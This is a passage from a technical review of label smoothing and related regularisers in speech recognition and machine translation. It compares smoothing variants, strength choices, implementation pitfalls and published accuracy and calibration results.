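|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.21 |
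| Full label smoothing | 75.91 |
| Only the comparison with lower scores | 75.98 |
| Only the comparison with higher scores | 73.63 |
| MaxSup | 76.12 |

The run that dropped to 73.63% exaggerates the effect. Ordinary smoothing divides the comparison by the number of classes, while this version divides it by the number of classes that score higher than the reference. If only one class out of 1,000 scores higher, the comparison is 1,000 times as strong as in ordinary smoothing. Removing the comparison at its normal strength gained only 0.07 points. MaxSup's advantage over label smoothing seems real but small. In repeated runs, the same network averaged 76.49% with MaxSup and 76.08% with label smoothing, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.16.

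These results are from image recognition, where a label that differs from the reference is usually wrong. In translation, ranking "sorceress" above the reference word "witch" also counts as an error, and MaxSup would push "sorceress" down harder. That could make the predictions sharper where alternatives are legitimate. MaxSup is easy to try in a speech recogniser or translator, but the image results are not a reason to expect a gain there.

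### Which tokens receive the probability

Uniform smoothing gives all wrong tokens equal probability. Chorowski and Jaitly compared two other ways of spreading the probability. Unigram smoothing gives each token a share proportional to its frequency in the training text. Neighbourhood smoothing divides the probability among the tokens one and two places away in the transcript, in a ratio of 5 to 2.

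The next table shows the three targets for the letter "t" in "witch", for a recogniser with 30 characters and α = 0.1. The frequencies are rough values chosen for the example.

| Character | Frequency in the text | Uniform | Unigram | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t (reference) | 8% | 0.9033 | 0.9080 | 0.9000 |
| i (one place before) | 6% | 0.0033 | 0.0060 | 0.0357 |
| c (one place after) | 2% | 0.0033 | 0.0020 | 0.0357 |
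| w (two places before) | 2% | 0.0033 | 0.0020 | 0.0143 |
| h (two places after) | 5% | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0143 |
| e | 10% | 0.0033 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| z | 0.1% | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0 |

Unigram smoothing avoids inflating the probability of very rare tokens, which matters more with word pieces than with letters. If "the" makes up 5% of the training text and the smoothing weight is 0.1, unigram smoothing adds 0.005 to its target probability at every step. With a vocabulary of 32,000, that is 1,600 times what uniform smoothing would add. But unigram frequencies ignore context, so "the" gets the same 0.005 even after "the green", where it makes no sense.

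Neighbourhood smoothing is based on the idea that a recogniser's typical mistake is to skip a character. After "wi", for example, a decoder that skips the "t" writes "c". At the optimum, neighbourhood smoothing makes "c" 25 times less likely than "t", against 271 times with uniform smoothing, so the search is more likely to keep "c" as an alternative. Letters outside the neighbourhood have a target of zero, as with hard targets, so their scores can keep falling without limit. The targets of repeated letters add up, so for the first "t" in "letter", the second "t" raises the target for "t" to 0.936. The first and last characters lack some neighbours, and a simple solution is to return the missing share to the reference character.

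Chorowski and Jaitly kept 0.95 of the target probability on the correct character with unigram smoothing and 0.9 with neighbourhood smoothing. In a small grid search, they found that a broad range of settings worked well, and the two schemes had similar error rates.

A language model can also take context into account. *Language Model Prior for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (Baziotis, Haddow and Birch, 2020) leaves the target unchanged and adds a second loss term that pulls the translator's predictions towards those of a language model. After "the green", a language model might give "light" and "tea" higher probability than "aardvark". With about 276,000 German-to-English training pairs, uniform smoothing reached a BLEU score of 28.4, the language-model term reached 30.2, and using both reached 30.3. Part of this advantage must come from the three million extra English sentences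 the language model was trained on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of spreading probability better across words.

Baziotis and colleagues trained the language model itself without smoothing because it was useful for how it ranked the less likely words, and uniform smoothing pushes all of those towards the same probability. The same caution applies to any model that will later provide training targets for another.

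The network can also learn how to divide the smoothing probability among the incorrect classes. *Label Smoothing++* (Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li, 2025) fixes the correct class at 0.9 and uses a trainable table to set how much of the remaining 0.1 goes to each other class, depending on which class is correct. On small photographs, the network learned to assign much of the 0.1 to "cat" when the correct class was "dog". The method beat uniform smoothing on most of the image datasets, and by smaller margins on three text classification tasks. The table has one row and one column per class, so a character recogniser would need about 900 entries, but a translator with 32,000 tokens would need about a billion. The method is therefore practical only for small vocabularies, unless someone finds a compact form of the table.

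### Smoothing over related sentences

All these methods change one token at a time, but a good alternative translation often differs in several places. Lukasik, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Label Smoothing for Sequence to Sequence Problems*, add whole sentences to the target. Their loss is

L = −log p(y | x) + (α/|R|) Σ −log p(y′ | x)

where the sum runs over the sentences y′ in R, a set of sentences related to the reference y. They find R in three steps:

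1. Use BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn every target sentence in the training data into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. For each reference, find the 100 sentences with the closest vectors.
3. Keep the five with the highest BLEU score against the reference.

For the reference "Exchange of experience and good practices", the two best matches were "Exchange of best practices" and "Exchange of information and best practices". If R contains only these two and α = 0.1, the reference has a weight of 1 and each match has a weight of 0.05. After "Exchange of", the target assigns probability only to words that continue a real sentence: 1/1.1 = 0.909 to "experience" and 0.045 each to "best" and "information".

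Some matches are not translations of the source. For "Yesterday, he scored a 94 on his final", the best match was "He had 94 points in the final test yesterday", but the second best was about a child who scored 9 points on the Apgar test, a health check for newborns. Training on such a sentence raises the probability of a wrong translation.

Even so, the method beat uniform smoothing on three language pairs. With α = 0.1, it raised BLEU from 28.7 to 30.0 for English to German and from 21.5 to 22.8 for English to Czech. For English to French it made no difference at that strength, but with α = 0.01 it raised BLEU from 39.9 to 40.8. Lukasik and colleagues found no improvement when they skipped the BLEU ranking in the filtering step. For Czech, using three or ten related sentences gave lower scores than using five. More related sentences also require more computation, because the decoder must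 process each one.

### More smoothing for confident predictions

A single α applies the same pressure to predictions that are too confident and to predictions that are not confident enough. *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* introduced graduated smoothing to treat them differently. The recipe needs two training runs:

1. Train a model with ordinary label smoothing.
2. Use it to estimate the confidence for every token in the training set.
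3. Train a new model with α = 0.3 for tokens with a confidence above 0.7, α = 0 for those below 0.3, and α = 0.1 for the rest.

If the first model has confidences of 0.95 for "green", 0.5 for "witch" and 0.1 for "arrived", the new targets for these words are about 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The low-confidence word, "arrived", gets a hard target, so training pushes its probability up as far as possible.

The researchers tested the method on English-to-German translation and measured calibration on the model's own output:

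| | Ordinary smoothing | Graduated smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (%) | 14.26 | 5.07 |
| Overconfident tokens | 39.7% | 29.1% |
| Underconfident tokens | 14.1% | 31.6% |
| BLEU, beam width 10 | 27.65 | 27.76 |
| BLEU, beam width 100 | 27.68 | 28.07 |

The calibration error fell by almost two thirds, but the share of underconfident tokens more than doubled. The BLEU gain of 0.11 points at the usual beam width is too small to mean much, but the gain of 0.39 at width 100 is more convincing. According to the reliability diagrams, the method mainly corrected predictions with confidences between 0.4 and 0.8. It corrected the most confident predictions less, although they receive the strongest smoothing.

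The fall in ECE probably overstates the improvement. The edit-distance labels count valid paraphrases as errors, so a model can look better calibrated just by being less confident. The model with ordinary smoothing was already well calibrated on correct prefixes, and a target of 0.7 for easy tokens could well make a model underconfident there. Anyone using graduated smoothing should measure calibration in both settings before relying on the probabilities.

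### Choosing the strength

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 nearly all use α = 0.1, regardless of model size. In translation, *Climbing the Ladder* (2026) uses it for a 6.7-million-parameter network trained on a CPU, and *SuTRA* (2026) uses it for a model with three encoder layers, three decoder layers and vectors of 100 numbers. *Get away with less* (2026) and *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) use the same value in the popular toolkits fairseq and OpenNMT-py.

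Speech models also tend to use a smoothing value of 0.1. *DeCRED* (2025), which recognises English, and *FAMA* (2025), which transcribes and translates English and Italian, both use it. So does Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *VISAI OpenSpeech*, for a recogniser of Thai, English and Chinese with 337 million parameters and 71,500 hours of training audio. Its encoder feeds both an attention decoder and a second output layer that labels short slices of audio. The smoothing applies only to the decoder's loss, which has a weight of 0.7 in the total. If the smoothing is uniform, a decoder that fitted its targets perfectly would still contribute about 0.93 to the logged training loss.

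Fine-tuning recipes are less uniform. Altinok (2025) fine-tuned Whisper with smoothed targets in *Mind the Gap*. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) lists detailed settings for fine-tuning Whisper and the speech translation model SeamlessM4T, but label smoothing is not among them. Fine-tuning on hard targets can undo earlier smoothing, because a reference token whose probability had settled at 0.9 again has a gradient of −0.1, which pushes its score up.

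This agreement is only weak evidence that 0.1 is the best value. *FEA-SLT* (2026), a system that translates sign language from video, adopts 0.1 as standard practice and reports a score 0.8 BLEU lower without smoothing. That supports smoothing, but it doesn't show whether 0.05 or 0.2 would have done better. Dropout, another guard against overfitting, ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 in these recipes, so people seem to adjust dropout to the task but not α.

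The best value of α probably varies between datasets. If 60% of translators write "witch" and 40% write "sorceress", and there is enough training data to show both, a model with α = 0.1 learns 0.54 and 0.36, which makes it underconfident by six percentage points about "witch". Smoothing improves calibration only by offsetting overconfidence that training would otherwise produce. A small dataset repeated many times in training probably needs more smoothing than a large one used once or twice. Chaksangchaichot's model went through each language's data only 1.85 times on average before fine-tuning, so it would be a good model for testing weaker smoothing.

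For a single training run, α = 0.1 is a reasonable choice. With enough compute for several runs, it makes sense to try 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and compare three validation metrics: WER or BLEU at the beam width used in deployment, unsmoothed NLL, and average confidence minus accuracy on correct prefixes. A negative difference is a sign that α is too high for good calibration, even if it gives the lowest error rate.

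### Padding and forbidden tokens

Sentences in a batch have different lengths, so programs extend the shorter ones with a padding token. The loss must ignore these positions. A smoothed loss has two terms to mask, and it is easy to mask the NLL and forget U. Every padding position would then train the decoder towards a uniform distribution.

The safe order is to compute the whole smoothed loss first and then apply the mask. Altinok does this with

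loss = Σ_i m_i · L_i / Σ_i m_i

where m_i is 1 for positions that count and 0 for the others. Dividing by the sum of the mask keeps the loss from depending on how much padding a batch happens to contain. Altinok's mask selects the words in the middle 30 seconds of a 40-second clip, but the same formula works for padding. *DeCRED* masks transcripts in a similar way to leave out hesitation markers and unfinished words such as "re-", so the model isn't penalised for unclear speech.

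The vocabulary usually also includes the padding token, start tokens, language tags and other symbols that should never appear in the text. One such token makes no practical difference, but Chaksangchaichot's vocabulary of 21,885 entries includes 888 special, byte and timestamp tokens and 4,800 pieces of Chinese text. Uniform smoothing at 0.1 would assign about 0.4% of the probability in every target to the first group and, in a Thai transcript, another 2.2% to Chinese.

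Some programs forbid tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of exactly zero. A uniform target still assigns them α/V, so the loss becomes infinite. Spreading α over only the allowed tokens, with V set to their number, keeps the loss finite.

### The end token

The end token also receives α/V at every step before the end. With α = 0.1, this is 0.000003 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but 0.0033 for one of 30 characters. If a character model matched these targets exactly, the chance that a random sample would stop before the hundredth character is 1 − (1 − 0.0033)^100 ≈ 28%. Beam search is less likely to stop early this way because it looks for probable outputs instead of sampling at random, though smoothing still affects the length of its outputs.

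Compared with uniform smoothing, unigram smoothing gives the end token much more probability in a word-piece vocabulary and much less in a character vocabulary. The token appears once per sentence, so in sentences of 25 word pieces it makes up 1/26 of the text and receives 0.0038 at α = 0.1, about 1,200 times its uniform share. In transcripts of 100 characters, it makes up 1/101 of the text and receives 0.0010, less than a third of its uniform share. An implementer can avoid the problem by giving the end token no smoothing mass before the final step.

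At the final step, the end token is the reference token, and label smoothing sets its target to about 0.9 even when the sentence is plainly complete. This may be why Kumar and Sarawagi's smoothed transformer was underconfident about the end token. With a hard target at this step alone, the model would no longer be trained toward 0.9, but it could become overconfident about ending the sentence.

### Memory with large vocabularies

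For a batch of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the table of scores takes up about half a gigabyte at four bytes per number. Language models now often have much larger vocabularies. Huang and colleagues measured the cost for 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, where the table has about two billion entries:

| Program | Memory for loss and gradients, α = 0 | Memory, α > 0 | Time, α > 0 |
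|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | 28,000 MB | 28,000 MB | 105 ms |
| Compiled PyTorch | 8,000 MB | 16,000 MB | 62 ms |
| Huang and colleagues' kernel | 1,164 MB | 1,164 MB | 73 ms |

Memory-saving programs for the hard-target loss process the vocabulary in blocks, keeping only the reference token's score and a running sum of exponentials instead of the full table of scores. Many don't support smoothing, because the smoothed loss also includes every other token's score. Huang and colleagues wrote a GPU program that adds up those scores block by block in the same pass.

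A program can also add the extra loss, α · (reference score − mean score), to the output of an existing hard-target routine. Each score is normally the dot product of the decoder's vector with the token's vector, so the mean score is the dot product of the decoder's vector with the average token vector, which the program can compute once per training step. This shortcut doesn't work for models that cap their scores, such as Gemma 2, because the mean of capped scores is no longer a single dot product.

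Large vocabularies can also make smoothing less useful. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Llama 3 to follow instructions, smoothing clearly improved the eight-billion-parameter model's calibration on multiple-choice questions, but it did much less for the three-billion and one-billion models. They attribute this to the small models' short vectors, which limit how far one score can rise above a very large number of others and so leave less room for overconfidence. The gap needed for a probability of 0.9 is 12.6 with 32,000 tokens and 14.7 with 256,000. For a small model with a vocabulary that large, it makes sense to check for overconfidence before adding smoothing.

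## How much label smoothing improves accuracy, and why

Label smoothing often improves a model's output as well as its calibration, but the improvement varies a lot. In the first speech recognition experiments, it removed about a quarter of the word errors. In translation, reported gains range from 0.1 to more than 2 BLEU. They are usually smallest for models that have plenty of training data and already use another method against overfitting.

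### Speech recognition

The best-known result dates from 2016. Chorowski and Jaitly trained a small recogniser, with 6.6 million parameters, on the *Wall Street Journal* recordings and compared hard targets with two kinds of smoothing. Each word error rate is the average of two runs:

| Training targets | Validation, no language model (%) | Test, no language model (%) | Validation, with language model (%) | Test, with language model (%) |
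|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 17.9 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
| Unigram smoothing | 13.7 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Neighbourhood smoothing | 14.1 | 10.7 | 9.7 | 6.7 |

Label smoothing cut the test error by about 25% without a language model and by 21% to 25% with one. The experiments without a language model used a beam width of 10 and no reward for longer transcripts. Those with one typically used a beam width of 200 and a reward for covering more of the recording, with the decoding settings tuned for each run on the validation set.

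Two runs are too few to say which kind of smoothing is better. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017), Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues trained a similar recogniser six times with unigram smoothing. Its test error averaged 11.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, so the gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 points between the two methods could easily be due to chance. Uniform smoothing reached 11.3%, but only after they masked outputs that never occur as targets, such as the start token. Chorowski also co-wrote this paper, and its baseline figures match the earlier ones exactly, so it is more an extension of the 2016 experiment than an independent confirmation.

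Pereyra and colleagues also tested smoothing on TIMIT, which has only 3,512 training recordings and where the model outputs speech sounds instead of letters. The share of wrong sounds fell from 23.2% to 21.6%, averaged over five runs. This 7% relative reduction is much smaller than the one on the *Wall Street Journal* recordings, possibly because the TIMIT baseline already used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each training step.

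In Chorowski and Jaitly's temperature test, where tuning did not help the smoothed network, neighbourhood smoothing also lowered the word error rate under greedy decoding by nearly 3 points. (A 2025 survey, *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement*, describes this as a 3% reduction in character errors, but the original figure is for word errors.) Greedy decoding involves no real search, so this gain must come from better next-character predictions. At a beam width of 10, neighbourhood smoothing lowered the validation error by 3.8 points. If the runs are comparable, about three quarters of that 3.8-point gain came from better predictions and at most a quarter from better search.

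These are old results from small corpora. A recogniser like Chaksangchaichot's, trained on far more audio with few repeated passes, has much less chance to overfit, so smoothing is unlikely to remove a quarter of its errors.

### Translation

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, reports a small test on English-to-German news. All the models trained on about 4.5 million sentence pairs, and the scores come from a validation set at a beam width of 4:

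| Smoothing strength | Dropout | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 25.3 | 4.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.8 | 4.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 25.7 | 5.47 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 24.6 | 5.77 |

Label smoothing added 0.5 BLEU, less than half of what dropout added. It also made perplexity worse, which Gao, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe as a general pattern in *Towards a Better Understanding of Label Smoothing in Neural Machine Translation*.

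A model can translate better while giving the reference a lower probability. Suppose we replace each probability p in a finished model's output with 0.9p + 0.1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. The order of the tokens stays the same at every step, so greedy decoding produces the same text. The reference token keeps at least 90% of its old probability, so perplexity rises by at most 11%. The actual rise, from 4.67 to 4.92, is only 5%, and it needn't mean that the model has become worse at choosing words.

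How much smoothing helps depends heavily on dropout. Pereyra and colleagues tested both methods on a recurrent network, and *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* tested them on a transformer. Both used English-to-German news data and about the same number of sentence pairs:

| Model and beam width | No dropout, hard targets | No dropout, smoothed | Gain | Dropout, hard targets | Dropout, smoothed | Gain |
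|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, width 12 | 21.24 | 22.42 | 1.18 | 23.41 | 23.52 | 0.11 |
| Transformer, width 10 | 23.03 | 24.51 | 1.48 | 27.52 | 27.65 | 0.13 |
| Transformer, width 100 | 22.90 | 24.58 | 1.68 | 26.93 | 27.68 | 0.75 |

Although the two networks are very different, smoothing added more than 1 BLEU to both without dropout and hardly anything with it, at ordinary beam widths. Pereyra and colleagues trained each recurrent model with dropout five times, and the standard errors were 0.03 and 0.04, so the gain of 0.11 BLEU is probably real, but it is too small for a reader to notice.

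Label smoothing tends to help more on smaller datasets. In *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, Peters and Martins (2021) trained transformers on 200,000 to 610,000 sentence pairs. Smoothing improved all six translation directions by 0.31 to 0.88 BLEU, averaged over three runs.

Other methods can improve accuracy more than label smoothing does. In *Sentence-wise Smooth Regularization for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2018), label smoothing alone raised a German-to-English model's BLEU score from 31.88 to 32.20. A penalty that evens out the probabilities of the tokens within a sentence raised it to 33.04, and using both raised it to 33.47.

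### Newer comparisons and null results

*Label Smoothing Improves Neural Source Code Summarization* (2023) tests smoothing on models that write short descriptions of computer code. The researchers trained each model with and without smoothing on each of three datasets. Smoothing improved most models, though not all of them on the full Java dataset. On a smaller Java dataset, the largest gain was 8.3% in BLEU, for a model called Code2seq. The researchers suggest that the transformer's built-in dropout may explain some of the difference between models, which would fit the results from translation.

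With label smoothing, *FEA-SLT*, a sign language translator from 2026, scored 0.8 BLEU higher. Its ROUGE-L score, which also measures overlap with the reference, rose from 47.76 to 48.63. The test gives only one score per metric with smoothing and one without, so it doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

In 2025 fine-tuning experiments on large language models by Huang and colleagues, label smoothing improved calibration on multiple-choice questions but had a negligible effect on accuracy. This task is not closely comparable to translation, because picking one of four letters involves no beam search or long output.

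In image classifiers, too, smoothing can change a network's confidence without changing its accuracy. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports 80.9% accuracy on ImageNet both with and without smoothing. On CIFAR-10, a small ten-class dataset, accuracy was 86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it. The 1.7-point gain that Zhou and colleagues found on ImageNet came from a network trained without Mixup or CutMix, which blend training images and also guard against overfitting.

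### Less overfitting

Much of this evidence suggests that smoothing helps mainly by reducing overfitting. If smoothing and dropout both keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely, a model that already uses one should gain less from the other, and it did. The gain should also be larger with less data, which is roughly true of the translation results.

Label smoothing also improved greedy speech recognition by 3 points. Changing the temperature could not have produced this gain, so the smoothed network must have learned something different. Chorowski and Jaitly describe the network as better regularised.

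Smoothing also helps on tasks with a single right answer, so its benefit can't come only from allowing for synonyms. Peters and Martins trained models to inflect words, for example to form a past tense. Each model trained on about 10,000 examples from one language and only 100 from the language it was tested on. Across 100 language pairs, smoothing raised the average share of correct forms from 50.2% to 52.7%.

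If smoothing simply reduced overfitting, we would expect it to lower the loss on new data. Pereyra and colleagues found this for a model that predicts the next word of English text. Uniform smoothing lowered its test perplexity from 78.4 to 76.6, even though the baseline already used 65% dropout.

In translation, however, smoothing made the loss worse. Müller and colleagues trained English-to-German transformers with and without smoothing, and the unsmoothed network had a better NLL at every temperature they tried. The smoothed one still had a better BLEU score, so smoothing must have improved the choices that matter for the output while making other probabilities worse.

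Results from Meister and colleagues suggest that label smoothing mainly disrupts the ranking of unlikely words. They ranked the whole vocabulary by probability at each step and looked up the rank of the reference word. Models with more smoothing ranked the reference word lower on average, despite their higher BLEU scores. These results could both hold if most of the change is far down the list. A reference word that drops from 500th to 2,000th place pulls the average down a lot, but it was never going to appear in the translation. Uniform smoothing is likely to scramble the order of these low-ranked words because it trains all the wrong words towards the same probability.

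So "less overfitting" describes the change in the model's top choices well, but it poorly describes the change in its probabilities as a whole.

### Better-calibrated search

Another possibility is that smoothing helps by making probabilities more accurate, which lets beam search compare hypotheses more fairly. Müller and colleagues' temperature experiment is the most direct test of this. These are their calibration errors for the next token after a correct prefix:

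| English-to-German transformer | Temperature | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 1 | 0.056 |
| Hard targets | 1.13 | 0.018 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.1 | 1 | 0.019 |

Müller and colleagues conclude that better calibration explains only part of the smoothed model's higher BLEU score. A temperature of 1.13 calibrated the unsmoothed model as well as smoothing did, but it improved BLEU only slightly, and the smoothed model still scored higher. For the smoothed model, moving the temperature away from 1 made both calibration and BLEU worse.

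The two models could have the same ECE on correct prefixes and still differ in the other probabilities that beam search compares, so calibration could explain more of the accuracy gain than the experiment shows.

The results at a beam width of 100 suggest that label smoothing helps partly through its effect on beam search. With dropout, the unsmoothed transformer lost 0.59 BLEU when the beam widened from 10 to 100, while the smoothed one gained 0.03. Smoothing therefore raised BLEU by 0.75 with the wide beam and only 0.13 with the narrow one.

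The calibration errors from the same experiment fit less well. They describe tokens in the model's own output at a beam width of 10:

| Smoothing | Dropout | ECE (%) | BLEU, width 10 | Change in BLEU at width 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25.49 | 23.03 | −0.13 |
| Yes | No | 14.99 | 24.51 | +0.07 |
| No | Yes | 20.75 | 27.52 | −0.59 |
| Yes | Yes | 14.26 | 27.65 | +0.03 |

The worst-calibrated model, which used neither dropout nor smoothing, lost less from the wide beam than the model with dropout alone. The model with smoothing alone was much better calibrated than the one with dropout alone but scored 3 BLEU lower. The paper notes that lowering the ECE brought only marginal gains in BLEU. Smoothing seems to protect against wide beams, but the ECE doesn't predict how much a model will lose from them.

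Chorowski and Jaitly also thought overconfidence made search worse by making it hard to balance the recogniser against a language model. If so, the language model should help more after smoothing, but their error rates show little sign of this. Adding the language model, together with the wider beam and the coverage reward, cut the test error by 37% with hard targets, 37% with neighbourhood smoothing and 34% with unigram smoothing.

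### The confidence penalty and a wider family

Label smoothing raises the entropy of a model's predictions, and perhaps any method that does so would work equally well. The most direct alternative is the confidence penalty, which Pereyra and colleagues tested in 2017. It keeps the hard target and subtracts a multiple of the entropy from the loss:

L = NLL − β · H(p)

The gradient on the score of token k becomes

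p(k) − q(k) + β · p(k) · (log p(k) + H)

In the example with "witch", "mage" and "sorceress", β = 0.2 changes the gradients from −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090 to −0.278, 0.217 and 0.062. Training still raises the score of "witch", but less strongly. The extra term contains the factor p(k), so it has almost no effect on a token with almost no probability. Uniform smoothing, by contrast, keeps raising the score of "aardvark" until its probability reaches α/V.

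A variant applies the penalty only when the entropy falls below a chosen threshold. In early experiments this made training faster, but it adds another number to tune, and Pereyra and colleagues mostly got comparable results without it.

The confidence penalty did about as well as label smoothing in the translation experiment, where they scored 22.52 and 22.42 BLEU without dropout. It did worse on *Wall Street Journal* speech recognition, with a word error rate of 12.7% against 11.3% for uniform label smoothing.

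Meister and colleagues showed in 2020 that both methods belong to one family. Let u be the uniform distribution and r a number between 0 and 1. (They call it α, which already stands for the smoothing strength.) The penalty is

J_r = [H((1 − r)u + r·p) − (1 − r)·H(u) − r·H(p)] / (r(1 − r))

and the loss is NLL + β · J_r. The formula mixes the model's distribution with the uniform one and measures how far the entropy of the mixture exceeds the weighted average of the two entropies. The excess is zero when p is already uniform and grows as p moves away from it.

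As r approaches 0, J_r becomes log V − H(p), which is the confidence penalty plus a constant. As r approaches 1, it becomes −(1/V) Σ log p(k) − log V, which is the extra term in label smoothing plus a constant. A smoothing strength of α corresponds to β = α/(1 − α), so the usual α of 0.1 gives a β of about 0.11.

They trained transformers on three translation datasets, one of news and two of transcribed talks. Each cell gives the test BLEU score, followed in brackets by the entropy as a share of its maximum, log V:

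| Training method | German to English, news | German to English, talks | French to English, talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets only | 31.1 (0.11) | 35.7 (0.10) | 35.2 (0.15) |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 31.3 (0.23) | 36.9 (0.18) | 36.5 (0.18) |
| Label smoothing, tuned | 31.7 (0.38) | 37.2 (0.40) | 37.5 (0.47) |
| Confidence penalty, tuned | 31.6 (0.55) | 37.5 (0.81) | 37.4 (0.86) |
| Best member of the family | 32.0 (0.47) | 37.5 (0.56) | 37.6 (0.37) |

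The standard deviation between runs was below 0.16 BLEU. (The paper prints a gain of 0.8 next to the French score of 36.5, but the scores differ by 1.3, so one of the figures must be a slip.)

With enough tuning, the smoothing strength mattered more than the choice of method, which made little difference. Converted to the usual scale, the tuned strengths were 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41, well above the customary 0.1, and they gained another 0.3 to 1.0 BLEU. Stronger smoothing isn't always better. *Attention Is All You Need* found no benefit in going from 0.1 to 0.2, and Pereyra and colleagues settled on 0.1 after trying values up to 0.5. For a small translation dataset, it still seems worth extending the search to 0.3 and 0.4.

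The confidence penalty was also easier to tune. Many values of β scored within 0.4 BLEU of the best, while label smoothing had a much narrower range of good values. These methods helped less in summarisation. When Meister and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder, on news articles, label smoothing and the confidence penalty each raised ROUGE-L from 40.5 to 40.9.

### Higher entropy as such

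The BLEU scores of these models rise, level off and then fall as entropy increases, so flattening helps only up to a point. Meister and colleagues conclude that a model's entropy largely explains its performance, and they suggest tuning for a particular entropy instead of a particular method.

That claim is stronger than their results support. They measured how much knowing a model's entropy, or the choice of r, reduces uncertainty about its BLEU score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was about 0.25 for entropy and about 0.05 for r, so entropy predicts BLEU better but leaves most of the variation unexplained. A statistical test also showed that r made a difference among models with the same entropy. Performance began to fall at a lower entropy for methods close to label smoothing than for methods close to the confidence penalty. In the German talks, the best confidence penalty model had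 twice the entropy of the best label smoothing model and a BLEU score only 0.3 higher.

Their comparison of beam widths is more revealing. They grouped convolutional models by entropy and decoded the validation set of German talks with each:

| Beam width | Entropy below 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 32.8 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 33.1 |
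| 3 | 34.2 | 34.9 | 35.0 | 34.8 | 34.5 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 35.1 | 34.9 | 34.6 |
| 10 | 34.4 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 34.7 |

The middle group scores 0.8 BLEU higher than the sharpest group at every beam width, including greedy decoding. Greedy decoding depends only on the order of the tokens, so higher entropy can't be the direct cause of the greedy gain. More likely, the penalties train the network to make better first choices, and higher entropy is a side effect that reflects how strongly they affected it.

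The same figures are evidence against the idea that sharp predictions make beam search less effective, at least in translation with beam widths up to 10. Widening the beam from 1 to 10 added 1.6 BLEU for the sharpest models and 1.5 or 1.6 for all the others. If the sharp models' beams were full of useless near-duplicates, they should have gained less. This doesn't conflict with the protection that smoothing gave at a width of 100, because these figures don't cover widths above 10.

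*Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (2026) flattened predictions without retraining by varying the temperature of the language model that guides a speech recogniser. On one audiobook test set, the language model's perplexity ranged from 33.8 to 134.9, but the word error rate stayed between 4.02% and 4.14%.

Much of that stability arises because the researchers re-tuned the language model's weight λ at each temperature. For a token with score l at temperature T, the language model contributes λ(l/T − log Z) to the search. Doubling T halves the first part and doubling λ restores it, so only the normalising term, λ log Z, still differs. The experiment didn't involve label smoothing, but it is another case where a large change in entropy alone had almost no effect on the output.

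### Zero probabilities and entmax

Meister and colleagues object to label smoothing on theoretical grounds because it prevents a model from assigning zero probability to any token, even though some continuations of a sentence are impossible. The smoothing penalty contains the term −(1/V) log p(k) for every token k in a vocabulary of size V, and this term grows without limit as p(k) approaches zero. The corresponding term in the confidence penalty, p(k) log p(k), shrinks to zero.

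Suppose "witch" has a probability of 0.7, "sorceress" has the tiny probability in the first column, and "mage" has the rest:

| Probability of "sorceress" | Confidence penalty, r → 0 | Label smoothing, r → 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 0.49 | 2.49 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.49 | 5.56 |

A softmax can't produce an exact zero, so it can only make a word's probability very small. Among models with nearly the same entropy, 54% of words had a probability below 0.000045 with the confidence penalty, compared with 38% with label smoothing. The experiment doesn't show that this difference affected translation quality.

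Peters and Martins tested models that can assign exact zeros. They replaced the softmax with entmax, a family of functions that cut off low scores. In the version they used for translation,

p(k) = max(0, l_k/2 − c)²

where c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, c is 0.089. "Witch" then gets 0.83, "mage" gets 0.17 and "sorceress" gets exactly zero, where the softmax gave 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. In the trained models, only about 0.1% of the vocabulary had any probability at a typical step, or some 16 words out of 18,000.

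Ordinary label smoothing would give such a model an infinite loss. Peters and Martins therefore put the smoothed target into the loss function that belongs to entmax. Apart from a constant, this adds α · (reference score − mean score), the same penalty as with a softmax. They chose the smoothing strength on validation data and averaged the BLEU scores of three runs:

| Direction | Softmax, hard | Softmax, smoothed | Entmax, hard | Entmax, smoothed |
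|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 27.05 | 27.72 | 28.12 | 28.11 |
| English to German | 23.36 | 24.24 | 24.03 | 24.36 |
| Japanese to English | 20.52 | 20.99 | 21.23 | 21.34 |
| English to Japanese | 26.94 | 27.28 | 27.58 | 27.58 |
| Romanian to English | 29.41 | 30.03 | 30.27 | 30.37 |
| English to Romanian | 22.84 | 23.15 | 23.74 | 23.47 |

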